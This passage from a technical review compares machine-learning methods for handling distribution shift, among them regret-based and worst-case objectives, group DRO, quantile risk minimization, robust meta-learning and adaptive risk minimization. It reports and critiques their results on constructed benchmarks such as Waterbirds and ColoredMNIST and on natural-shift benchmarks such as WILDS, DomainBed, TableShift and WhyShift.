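Regret also has a statistical advantage, because when two predictors face the same noisy outcomes, much of the noise cancels in the difference between their losses. Suppose the adversary can multiply the weight of a case by at most $B$. For squared error and a convex set of predictors, the part of the regret bound that comes from sampling error shrinks like $B/n$, while Agarwal and Zhang show that the worst-case risk of DRO may approach its optimum no faster than about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

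Their example against regret has three predictors. The risks are listed below, with 0.01 in place of a small quantity that the example leaves unspecified.

| Predictor | Risk, environment 1 | Risk, environment 2 | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The regret rule picks predictor 2, although predictor 3's risk is only 0.01 higher in the first environment and is 0.50 lower in the second. This happens because regret in the first environment is measured against predictor 1, which neither rule would choose. Without predictor 1, the largest regret would be 0.50 for predictor 2 and 0.01 for predictor 3, so the regret rule would pick predictor 3. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that overfitting can produce such cases in practice, because it can make the lowest risks in different environments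 come from very different predictors.

### Who sets the level of caution

A common objection to the intermediate objectives is that their parameters are hard to justify. Small changes can reverse a decision. In the five-hospital example, the choice between A and B switches at $\alpha=0.8$, at the worst 70 percent and at $\epsilon=0.107$. The same number can also mean different things in different methods. Chen and colleagues distinguish an adversary who adds a share $\epsilon$ of bad cases from one who deletes a share $\epsilon$ of easy ones. Deleting is equivalent to using the conditional value at risk. With $\epsilon=0.2$, deleting raises the fifth hospital's weight from 20 to 25 percent, which leaves A the better choice, while adding raises it to 36 percent, which makes B better.

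$\alpha$ can be interpreted as the share of environments in which a model has to work, and Eastwood and colleagues suggest that people in medicine could specify that share. In their own experiments, however, they often treated $\alpha$ as a tuning parameter. For one collection of image benchmarks, they drew it at random between 0.5 and 0.99. For ColoredMNIST, a digit-recognition task with artificial colors and two training environments, every candidate value was within $e^{-100}$ of 1, which is too close to 1 to be interpreted literally as a probability over any feasible number of environments. They chose among these candidates using data from the test environment.

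The mean and the maximum are each one setting of such a parameter, so choosing either is open to the same objection. Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, argue that the developer often should not make this choice. An engineer who trains a model on data from European hospitals may not know whether doctors will use it in Europe or elsewhere, and the doctors are better placed to decide how much risk to accept. Singh and colleagues therefore train for the whole range of conditional-value-at-risk levels at once and let the operator set the level at deployment.

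Until someone sets the level, their framework ranks one predictor above another only if the first does at least as well under every distribution in the set. If the set contains all mixtures of the five hospitals, neither A nor B ranks above the other, but the predictor with errors of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 15 percent ranks above both. Postponing the choice helps if the doctor knows something about the local patients that the engineer did not. Otherwise, the doctor faces the engineer's original problem.

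Singh and colleagues also question the meta-distribution. They cite the statistician Peter Walley's argument that, to be coherent, anyone who acts on probabilities over distributions must act as if there were a single distribution. They infer that assuming a meta-distribution amounts to assuming no shift. Their inference holds for a single predictor and the mean risk, since A's 12 percent is its error on patients pooled from all five hospitals. But it does not account for meta-learning, where 25 patients from one hospital provide information about the next patient there. It also does not cover quantiles and tail means over environments, which depend on whether A's errors are concentrated in one hospital or spread evenly.

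Another approach is to learn from experience how large a shift to guard against. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) trains several policies, each to minimize worst-case regret for a different size of shift in the task distribution. After deployment, Thompson sampling gradually finds the policy that does best.

They also calculate how much worse a policy does when it is trained for the wrong level of shift, using a simple model in which a robot has to find an unknown goal by trial and error. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals, and 99 percent of training tasks use one of 100 familiar goals. If the share of tasks with unfamiliar goals rises by 10 percentage points, a policy trained for the original mix needs 543 attempts on average, while a policy trained for that shift needs 376. If no shift occurs, the policy trained for the original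 mix needs 168 attempts and the one trained for the shift needs 221. The robot can find out which policy is better only by making these attempts, so the method suits tasks where a failed attempt does little harm and the shift stays the same long enough to learn from it.

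## Experiments in which the researcher constructs the shift

In a constructed test, the researcher decides how source and target differ, for example by putting the same birds in front of a different background or showing the same digits in a different color. If nothing else changes, the researcher knows the cause of any drop in accuracy and can make the shift larger or smaller. The drawback is that the researcher also decides, perhaps without noticing, which method's assumptions the test satisfies.

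### Group DRO on birds, faces and sentences

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which a shortcut works for most training cases. For Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95 percent of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95 percent of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird over land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often over water and over land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the model judges whether the person is blond. Blond men make up less than 1 percent of the training portraits. In MultiNLI, the model judges how two sentences are related, and sentence pairs containing a word like "never" are usually contradictions.

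With ordinary training settings, ERM's accuracy on the worst group was about 60 percent in Waterbirds, 41 percent in CelebA and 66 percent in MultiNLI, while its average accuracy was about 97, 95 and 82 percent. Group DRO with the same settings raised worst-group accuracy to 77 percent in Waterbirds but hardly changed it in the other two datasets. With the heavy penalty on large parameters described earlier or, for MultiNLI, early stopping, group DRO reached 85, 87 and 78 percent on the worst groups, and its average accuracy was only about a point below that of ordinary ERM. The penalty alone did not help, as ERM with the same penalty got 38 percent on the worst group in CelebA.

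Simpler methods later came close. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, trained ordinary models on data in which every class or group counts equally, and these did about as well as more elaborate methods. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrained only the last layer of an ERM network on a small set with equal groups and roughly matched group DRO. The ERM network had apparently learned to recognize the birds well enough and only gave the background too much weight.

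Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with rotated digits. Their training set has 32,292 images of handwritten digits at 14 angles, from 0 to 130 degrees, but only 108 images at each of the two largest angles. They measured test accuracy separately at each angle. ERM's accuracy was 74.5 percent at the worst angle and 93.6 percent on average. Group DRO's was 79.9 and 94.9 percent, and sampling all angles equally during training gave 80.3 and 95.1 percent. Here too, nearly all of the benefit came from giving rare groups more weight, and it didn't matter much whether an adversary chose the weights.

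### Income prediction in 2025

Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) reported a more recent test in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*. It uses the Adult Income data, which describe 47,621 people and whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained on samples with equal numbers of people at every level of education and tested on the natural mix of education levels. They defined six groups by race and income. Their own method combines two of the ambiguity sets described earlier, so its adversary can both reweight the groups and move cases within each group. The table gives means over ten runs, in percent.

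| Method | Mean of the six groups' accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7 | 8.2 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 51.7 | 2.9 |
| Group DRO | 69.5 | 56.1 |
| Combined method | 71.5 | 61.3 |

The first column is easy to misread because it gives 501 high earners of "other" race the same weight as 30,301 white people with lower incomes. A model that predicts a low income for everyone is right about three groups and wrong about the other three, so it scores 50 percent in the first column and 0 in the second, but it is right about 76 percent of people. ERM and Wasserstein DRO both come close to this trivial model. Konti and colleagues do not report ordinary accuracy, so their results do not show how much group DRO lowers it.

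It is also doubtful that the constructed shift caused the failures. In a second test, Konti and colleagues varied the share of people above a certain level of education from 10 to 90 percent. At every mix, ERM's mean accuracy stayed near 55 percent and its worst-group accuracy stayed below 10 percent. If education were the main problem, these figures should have changed. The unequal group sizes are a more likely cause, since only about a quarter of the people have high incomes. Because the groups are defined partly by income, a model can improve accuracy on its worst groups just by predicting high incomes more often. Sampling high and low incomes equally might therefore achieve much of what group DRO does, but the study did not include this baseline.

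Konti and colleagues explain that Wasserstein DRO failed because it draws one ambiguity set around the whole dataset, so large groups still dominate its loss. The combined method's lead over group DRO is less certain. In the first test, it led by 5 points in worst-group accuracy, but results varied by 4 to 6 points between runs. Its lead was larger in the second test, at 60 to 63 percent against 40 to 45. Konti and colleagues reported the combined method at its best setting of the penalty for moving a case, but this can't explain much of the lead, because in the first test its worst-group accuracy stayed above 58 percent at every penalty they tried.

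### A target outside the set

Group DRO protects against shifts to mixtures of its training groups. Eastwood and colleagues tested quantile risk minimization on ColoredMNIST, where the target doesn't resemble any such mixture. The model must tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), and each digit is red or green. A quarter of the labels don't match the digit's shape, so a model that relies on shape is right 75 percent of the time in every domain. A model that relies on color does better in training but fails in the target, as the following accuracies show.

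| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color only | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Shape only | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Color has both the higher mean accuracy and the higher minimum accuracy across the training environments, so ERM and group DRO both favor it. Group DRO's adversary can only mix the two environments, and color is right between 80 and 90 percent of the time in any mixture, so the adversary cannot produce a target where color is right 10 percent of the time. Consistent with this, ERM's accuracy in the target was 27.9 percent and group DRO's was at most 29.0 percent.

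Quantile risk minimization reached 71.4 percent, close to the 72.1 percent of a network trained on gray digits. It can do so because a high $\alpha$ penalizes differences between environments. One version of the algorithm fits a normal curve to the training risks, so its estimate of the $\alpha$-quantile is their mean plus $z_\alpha$ times their standard deviation, where $z_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard normal distribution. The color rule has error rates of 20 and 10 percent, with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of about 7.1, and the shape rule has 25 percent in both environments. The shape rule therefore wins when

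$$15+7.1\,z_\alpha>25,$$

which happens for $\alpha$ above about 0.92. Real networks train on a smoother loss than the error rate, and Eastwood and colleagues used values so close to 1 that $z_\alpha$ lies between 14 and 45. At $\alpha=0.5$, their model was best in the worse of the two training environments, which is what group DRO aims for. As $\alpha$ rose, its accuracy became more even across environments, until it ignored color.

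Quantile risk minimization reached only 53.4 percent when it started from random parameters, and the higher figure required some ordinary ERM training first. Training with ERM first also helped two other methods that favor equal behavior across environments. It raised invariant risk minimization from 52.5 to 69.7 percent and V-REx, which penalizes the variance of the risks, from 55.2 to 71.6 percent. The quantile method therefore had no advantage over V-REx here.

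Eastwood and colleagues tested whether $\alpha$ works as a probability by simulating 1,000 environments with 200,000 cases each, using a linear model like the insurer's. For each quantile of the true risk, the predictor trained for that quantile had the lowest risk, as the theory predicts. The estimated quantiles became less accurate with fewer environments.

The ranking on ColoredMNIST depends on how the relation between color and label changes. Suppose the target resembles the training data with probability $p$, in which case color is right 85 percent of the time, and otherwise color is right 10 percent of the time. The color rule's expected accuracy is then $10+75p$ percent, which exceeds the 75 percent accuracy of the shape rule when $p$ is above about 0.87. The published test uses $p=0$. It shows that some methods can learn to ignore a misleading feature, but not how often a developer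 should want them to.

### Meta-learning from a skewed mix of tasks

Collins and colleagues compared their task-robust version of MAML with the original on sine waves. In each task, the model must predict a wave from 5 or 10 of its points, which is harder when the amplitude is larger. In training, 95 percent of the tasks had amplitudes from 0.1 to 1.05 and 5 percent had amplitudes from 4.95 to 5. The test covered the whole range evenly in 490 narrow bands, about four-fifths of which lay in the gap between the two training ranges. Their guarantee does not apply in that gap, because a mixture of small and large waves contains no medium ones.

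Wang and colleagues later ran their tail-risk version on the same test, training it on the worst 30 percent of tasks. The table shows mean squared errors. For scale, always predicting zero would give an error of about 4.3 on average and 12.5 for the largest waves.

| Method | Mean, 5 points | Worst band, 5 points | Mean, 10 points | Worst band, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1.02 | 3.89 | 0.66 | 2.57 |
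| Task-robust MAML | 1.09 | 2.82 | 0.77 | 1.68 |
| Tail-risk MAML | 0.89 | 2.91 | 0.54 | 1.70 |

Task-robust MAML trades a little average accuracy for a much lower maximum error, as intended. However, the maxima are noisy because Collins and colleagues estimated the errors in all 490 bands from 5,000 test problems, about ten per band. The largest of 490 noisy estimates tends to be higher than the true maximum. Their 95 percent intervals for the two methods' maxima overlap slightly.

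Tail-risk MAML had a lower mean error than ordinary MAML. This is possible because ordinary MAML minimizes the mean error over the training tasks, where large waves are rare, and the test has many more of them. Wang and colleagues also attribute the gain to the shift in tasks. A cautious objective can thus improve the average if the shift makes hard tasks more common. The advantage did not depend much on the fraction of worst tasks used for training, and the tail-risk version mostly had the lowest mean error when that fraction was 20 percent or more. With smaller fractions, its results approached those of task-robust MAML.

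Collins and colleagues also used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Each problem asks the model to tell apart 5 or 20 characters from one alphabet after seeing one or a few examples of each. Ordinary MAML trained on all possible problems equally, so alphabets with more characters made up more of its training. An alphabet with 40 characters has about 12 times as many possible sets of 5 as an alphabet with 25 characters, and about 2.6 million times as many sets of 20. With 20 characters per problem, a few alphabets dominated MAML's training. The accuracies below, in percent, are for problems with 20 characters and one example of each.

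| Measure | MAML | Task-robust MAML |
|---|---|---|
| Training alphabets, weighted as in MAML's training | 99.2 | 92.2 |
| Training alphabets, weighted equally | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| Worst training alphabet | 33.9 | 82.4 |
| New alphabets, mean | 67.6 | 74.3 |
| Worst new alphabet | 49.7 | 58.4 |

The first two rows use the same models and alphabets and differ only in the weights, which reverse the ranking. The worst-case method also had the better average on new alphabets. With only five characters per problem, the mix was less skewed, and the averages on new alphabets were almost equal, at 93.5 percent for MAML and 93.1 percent for the task-robust version.

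The task-robust version also sampled all alphabets equally, so these results do not show that the worst-case objective was responsible for the improvement. Equal sampling accounted for nearly all the benefit of group DRO on rotated digits, and it may explain much of the improvement here. Training a MAML model on equally sampled alphabets would show how much each change contributed.

Tail-risk MAML had mixed results on images. Wang and colleagues trained it for the worst half of tasks and tested it on new Omniglot alphabets, with twenty characters per problem. Task-robust MAML was more accurate on the worst half of those tasks, with 68.5 percent against 66.4 percent for tail-risk MAML. On mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, tail-risk MAML did best on every measure. Its mean accuracy was 49.4 percent and its minimum was 47.1 percent, compared with 46.6 and 44.7 percent for MAML. But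 that test has only four new tasks, so the minimum is weak evidence about rare failures.

Lv and colleagues later extended these tests with a more accurate estimate of the threshold that defines the worst tasks. On mini-ImageNet, this raised mean accuracy by half a point and the minimum by a tenth of a point. The earlier experiments used small networks, but Lv and colleagues also applied tail-risk training to CLIP, a large pretrained model of images and text. This raised accuracy both on average and in the tail over 150 new tasks.

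In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the evidence is thinner. Lv and colleagues had a simulated robot navigate to 80 randomly chosen goals after a little exploration. The average return was −21.1 with MAML and −19.2 with their improved tail-risk method (closer to zero is better). On the worst half of goals, the returns were −29.2 and −28.4, a difference smaller than the variation between MAML's runs. They did not report the single worst goal because results for it fluctuated too much.

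To train on the hardest half of a batch, an algorithm has to try twice as many tasks as it trains on, which is slow when each trial is a robot's attempt to move. In *Fast and Robust*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead train a second model to predict how hard each task will be, so their method can choose from 64 times as many candidate tasks as it trains on. It also favors a varied selection, because otherwise the chosen tasks tend to concentrate in a small part of the range. They found that this made policies more robust than earlier methods did, including in tasks where the policy works from images, and that it sometimes sped up learning.

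### Models that can look at the target first

Zhang and colleagues' adaptive risk minimization, which adjusts a model using unlabelled target inputs, did better than ERM and group DRO on all four of their image tests. One test used the rotated digits, and another used handwriting from 35 people absent from the training data. The other two, CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C, use photographs with added distortions. For these, they trained on 56 distortions and tested on 22 others, mostly of different types. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy in the worst environment, followed by the average.

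| Method | Extra information | Rotated digits | New writers | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.5 / 93.6 | 62.4 / 79.1 | 54.1 / 70.4 | 20.3 / 41.9 |
| Group DRO | Training environments | 79.9 / 94.9 | 57.5 / 76.5 | 49.3 / 65.7 | 14.2 / 31.6 |
| Batch normalization at test time | Target inputs | 78.0 / 94.4 | 65.7 / 80.0 | 60.6 / 70.9 | 26.5 / 42.8 |
| Adaptive, batch normalization | Both | 83.3 / 95.6 | 64.5 / 83.2 | 61.7 / 72.4 | 28.3 / 43.3 |
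| Adaptive, context network | Both | 88.0 / 96.3 | 70.9 / 86.4 | 61.2 / 70.3 | 29.1 / 43.3 |

Group DRO beat ERM only on the rotated digits, where every test angle also occurs in training. With new writers or new distortions, it did worse than ERM even in the worst environment. One likely reason is that it concentrated on the hardest training environments, which may not resemble the hardest new ones.

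Zhang and colleagues state that they chose problems in which adaptation could help, to supplement older benchmarks that reward a single rule for all environments. ColoredMNIST is one such benchmark, since a rule based on shape works in all of its environments. The adaptive methods' success and group DRO's failures therefore reflect the choice of problems as much as the methods themselves. The experiments do show that each method can work in a real network when its assumptions hold, which a theorem about an idealized model cannot establish.

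The methods also use different information. Group DRO uses the environment label of each training case but no target data, while the adaptive methods also use a batch of target inputs. The two batch-normalization rows help to separate these advantages, because those methods adapt in the same way at test time and differ only in training, where the adaptive version draws each batch from a single environment. On CIFAR-10-C, worst-case accuracy rises by 6.5 points from ERM to the version that only uses target batches, and by another 1.1 points with training by environment. On Tiny ImageNet-C, the two gains are 6.2 and 1.8 points. Most of the improvement over ERM on distorted photographs therefore comes from using target inputs rather than from meta-learning.

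Training on batches that each came from a single environment mattered more for the context network, which summarizes a batch for the predictor. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on batches that mixed all environments, its accuracy on rotated digits at the worst angle fell from 88.0 to 63.5 percent, below that of ERM. A mixed batch carries no information about the environment of a particular case, so the network could not learn to use a batch from a single environment.

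Whether a comparison with ERM is fair depends on whether the developer will have a batch of target inputs at deployment. A phone that reads whole pages of one person's handwriting will have one, but a clinic that needs an answer for its first patient will not. Adaptive models may not need many inputs, though. On Tiny ImageNet-C, those that received images one at a time came close to their full accuracy within 50 images.

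A less visible advantage of constructing the shift is having validation data that resembles the target. Developers use validation data to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty or when to stop training. In ColoredMNIST's training environments, the color rule is right 85 percent of the time on average and the shape rule 75 percent. Selecting the model with the highest validation accuracy in those environments would therefore discard the models that succeed in the target. Eastwood and colleagues avoid this problem by using test data to choose $\alpha$, but a developer facing an unknown target would have no such data.

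Group labels in the validation data give a similar advantage. Idrissi and colleagues found that these labels matter much more for choosing between models than for training them. A method advertised as needing no group labels may still depend on them if its developers used worst-group validation accuracy to decide when to stop training.

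## Benchmarks built from shifts that occurred naturally

Researchers collect data in which source and target already differ, for example because two hospitals stain tissue differently or two states have different economies. They do this to learn how often a method's assumptions hold in practice, which constructed shifts cannot show.

### How researchers build and score the benchmarks

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled the ten datasets in *WILDS* with the help of experts in each field. They generally aim for a low average error when the test environments are new and a low maximum error when the test environments are subgroups of the training data. Several datasets combine both situations. The table lists the score for each dataset, followed by the results of ERM and group DRO on the target (higher is better).

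| Task | Environments | Score | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in photographs | Cameras | Macro F1, which counts all species equally | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Tumors in tissue slides | Hospitals | Average accuracy | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Genetic treatments of cells | Laboratory batches | Average accuracy | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Properties of molecules | Molecular structures | Average precision | 27.2 | 22.4 |
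| Wheat heads in fields | Places and times | Mean accuracy over photo sessions | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| Toxic online comments | Demographic groups mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Land use from satellites | Regions and years | Worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| Wealth from satellites | Countries, urban or rural | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Star ratings of reviews | Reviewers | Tenth percentile of reviewers' accuracies | 53.8 | 53.3 |
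| Code completion | Code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 67.9 | 65.9 |

Five of these scores are averages, and four measure performance at the low end. Koh and colleagues matched each score to its application. For example, ecologists care most about rare species, so common animals should not dominate the score for wildlife photographs. Satellite images of Africa are scarce, so an average over all images would hide poor accuracy there.

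Some of the averages cover very few environments. The tumor data come from five hospitals, and the test uses only one hospital not seen in training, so the result is based on a single draw from the meta-distribution.

A drop in accuracy from source to target may also have little to do with the shift. Wheat heads are harder to detect where farmers plant more densely, and even a model trained on images of those fields would make more errors there. Koh and colleagues therefore train a second model on a mix of source and target data where they can, and compare it on the same target data with the ordinary model, which is trained only on source data. For wheat, the second model's accuracy is 63.3 percent and the ordinary model's is 49.6 percent. The difference of 13.7 points is an estimate of the ordinary model's regret.

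*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which contains seven collections of images. Two were constructed by rotating or coloring digits. Another, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz train on all but one environment in a collection, test on the one left out, repeat this for every environment and average the accuracies. The score estimates the mean over $Q$, but from few draws, since the five collections without digits have only four or six environments each. Averaging also obscures large differences between environments. ERM's 85.7 percent on PACS is the mean of 97.8 percent on photographs, 88.1 on paintings, 79.1 on sketches and 78.0 on cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question how realistic such shifts are, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons would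 probably just label a few.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) uses 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, such as whether a patient will return to the hospital within 30 days. In each task, the source and target differ in one recorded variable, such as region, school or type of insurance. The paper reports accuracy on the target and how much it changes from the source. Another benchmark, TabReD, splits its data by date instead because its creators regard all tabular data as temporal, according to *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025).

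WILDS and TableShift include only datasets on which ordinary models did clearly worse after the shift. Koh and colleagues left several candidates out of WILDS because they showed no clear drop, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different places and Yelp reviews by different users. The benchmarks therefore cannot show how often natural shifts lower performance, which a developer would need to know to estimate a mean over $Q$.

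### Well-tuned ERM and the choice of settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings when the target is unknown. They compare three rules:

- Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out cases from the training environments. This assumes that the target resembles them.
- Leave out each training environment in turn, and choose the settings with the highest average accuracy on the environments left out. This matches the average-case goal, since it treats environments as draws from $Q$. (A developer with the worst-case goal could use the lowest accuracy instead of the average.)
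- Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out cases from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use this rule only to see how much better the choice could be.

They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods under these rules. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and test environment, and repeated the study three times. The table shows mean accuracy over the seven collections. MLDG is a version of MAML for targets without labelled data, and CORAL and MMD are designed to make a network's internal features similar in all environments.

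| Rule for choosing settings | ERM | MLDG | Group DRO | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from training environments | 67.0 | 66.8 | 65.5 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| One training environment left out | 63.8 | 64.2 | 61.8 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Held-out cases from the target | 68.9 | 69.1 | 68.4 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. Neither meta-learning nor worst-case training had a clear advantage here, even though meta-learning aims to improve this kind of average.

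ERM also beat the best results other researchers had published for these collections, with 67.5 percent against 65.5 on one set of pictures of household and office objects. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, more varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning. They note that competing methods might gain from the same improvements.

The averages depend heavily on single collections. ERM's average is 3.2 points lower when settings are chosen by leaving environments out than under the first rule, and the colored digits account for 2.5 of those points. Three quarters of group DRO's deficit under the first rule comes from DomainNet, the largest collection. With settings chosen on the target, invariant risk minimization has a slightly higher average than ERM (69.2 percent), but only because it gains 12 points on the colored digits. On the other six collections,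 it is 1.8 points worse on average.

In WILDS, group DRO scored below ERM on nine of the ten datasets, although some of the differences are within the variation between training runs. The exception is the toxic comments dataset, where the test groups also occur in training and the worst-performing group is rare. Two other methods, CORAL and invariant risk minimization, reached about 66 percent on that dataset, but Koh and colleagues attribute this gain to sampling rare groups more often, which their implementation of both methods happened to do.

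The adaptive methods that did so well on handwriting and distorted photographs did not do as well on DomainBed. Eastwood and colleagues later compared several methods on its five datasets without digits. Adaptive risk minimization averaged 61.7 percent accuracy, below ERM at 63.3, quantile risk minimization at 64.1 and CORAL at 64.6.

### Which shifts occur in tabular data

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, including group DRO and DRO with CVaR and chi-squared sets. None consistently did better than ordinary ensembles of decision trees such as XGBoost. The robust methods often lost less accuracy from source to target, but mainly because they were less accurate on the source. For example, a method that lowers source accuracy from 85 to 80 percent halves the gap even if target accuracy stays at 75 percent.

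The size of the drop was related to changes in the share of positive outcomes. Suppose a model is right about 90 percent of negative cases and 60 percent of positive ones. If positives rise from 10 to 40 percent of cases, its accuracy falls from 87 to 78 percent, even though it recognizes each kind of case as well as before. Methods designed for such changes did not close the gaps in TableShift, and they often reduced accuracy in both source and target.

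Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built WhyShift to find out which kinds of shift occur and whether the kind matters. By 2025 they had extended the study, now called *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, to 8 tabular datasets, 172 source-target pairs and 45 methods, with 90,000 configurations in total, each a method with one particular choice of settings. Conditional shift was the most common kind. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and the class of model (such as a neural network or an ensemble of trees) and its tuning affected accuracy more than the choice of ambiguity set.

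The detailed figures below come from the 2023 version, which has 5 datasets, 22 methods and 86,000 configurations. Most of its shifts are between places, as when developers build a model of incomes in California and then use it in Puerto Rico.

To separate the kinds of shift, Liu and colleagues use a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. It compares source and target on a *shared distribution* of inputs, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of an input in source and target, its density in the shared distribution is proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. The method then goes from source to target in three steps:

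1. Change the inputs from the source to the shared distribution, keeping the source's relation between inputs and outcomes.
2. Switch to the target's relation, keeping the shared inputs.
3. Change the inputs from the shared distribution to the target.

The change in error at the second step measures the conditional shift, and the other two changes measure the covariate shift. For example, suppose 80 percent of the source's patients are young and 80 percent of the target's are old. A model's error rate is 10 percent for young patients in both places, but for old patients it is 20 percent in the source and 30 percent in the target. The shared distribution has equal numbers of young and old patients. The overall error therefore goes from 12 percent on the source to 15 percent on the shared distribution with the source's error rates, then to 20 percent with the target's error rates, and finally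 to 26 percent on the target. Of the 14-point increase, 5 points are due to conditional shift.

Liu and colleagues attribute over half of the accuracy drop to conditional shift in 87 percent of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. They suggest that tables often omit something that affects the outcome, whereas a photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it.

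Liu and colleagues found one such omission in the income data. A model trained in California was correct for 81.7 percent of people there and 71.4 percent in Puerto Rico. Its inputs did not include whether someone spoke English well, which may affect earnings differently in the two places. When they added this from the original census survey, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7 percent, and the drop in accuracy between the two places shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same addition made no significant difference in South Dakota. In another test, they added 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to the training data. This helped more when the cases came from the kinds of people most affected by the conditional shift than when they were a random sample.

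Gardner and colleagues had tentatively suggested that covariate shift explained much of what changes in the share of positives did not. The two studies may disagree less than it seems, because they classify some shifts differently. When the share of positives changes for reasons the inputs do not capture, Liu and colleagues' decomposition treats the change as conditional shift, while Gardner and colleagues count it separately.

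### What the results mean for the worst-case goal

Most of these comparisons measure accuracy in one target at a time or average it over several. On a benchmark of the five hospitals in the earlier example, predictor B would be less accurate than A in four hospitals and on average, even though its maximum error is much lower. This result would show how much accuracy B gives up to limit its worst error, and would not be a reason to abandon the worst-case goal.

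A test of that goal should record the highest risk over many targets. The WILDS scores for regions, urban and rural areas, and reviewers are closer to this than an average is, and group DRO did no better than ERM on any of them. These results are evidence against relying on group DRO for protection in new places or years. The theory does not guarantee such protection, because group DRO protects only against mixtures of its training groups.

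The comparison in the 2023 version of WhyShift also varies the model class. Its DRO methods used neural networks, while most of their strongest competitors used trees, so a lower accuracy for DRO could come from the model class. DRO was competitive in three of the seven settings that Liu and colleagues examined closely and did worse in the others. For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, DRO's accuracy rose markedly when they chose its hyperparameters using a small labelled sample from the target. It did not rise markedly when they chose them by worst-subgroup accuracy in the source.

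The benchmarks therefore give little evidence that protecting against a generic ambiguity set also improves accuracy in a typical target. They are much weaker evidence against worst-case training with a well-chosen set. For example, a hospital that knows its scanners will change could build a set around that change, and none of these studies tests whether doing so would help.

In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt compared causal predictors, which use only probable causes of the outcome, with models that use every available input. On all 16 tabular tasks, the models with all inputs were more accurate in both source and target. This is compatible with the theory, in which causal predictors are best when the other inputs can change without limit. In the insurer example, ERM's worst-case error stays below the causal predictor's until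 prices can change by more than about 1.4. Natural shifts between US states may often be below such a threshold.

### Scoring the whole distribution of risks

Eastwood and colleagues used two WILDS datasets with many test environments to measure quantiles of the risk as well as its mean. One dataset contains wildlife photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. The table gives the risk over the test cameras in units of the loss, so lower is better.

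| Method | Mean | Median | 90 percent quantile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile method, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile method, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile method, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO did worse than ERM even on the hardest test camera, which is further evidence that the hardest training environment is a poor guide to the hardest new one. The quantile method with a high $\alpha$ improved both the mean and the tail. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that a high $\alpha$ did not hurt average performance because 48 cameras are a small sample and because WILDS test environments tend to be harder than the training environments. If the test cameras are harder, they are not random draws from $Q$, and the method's probabilistic guarantee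 does not strictly apply to them.

The results only roughly matched the choice of $\alpha$. The model trained for the median had a higher median risk than the one trained for the 90 percent quantile. With $\alpha=0.25$, the median risk was 2.70, far worse than ERM's. A lower loss also does not necessarily mean more correct identifications, since the loss depends on the model's confidence.

On the molecules, ERM had the lowest mean risk, 0.051, but its highest risk was 16.04. With $\alpha=0.99$, the quantile method had a mean risk of 0.053 and a highest risk of 7.16. The mean alone therefore shows almost no difference between them. However, the 43,793 test environments average only 3.6 molecules each, so a few unusual molecules could determine the highest risk.

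### Noise in worst-group scores

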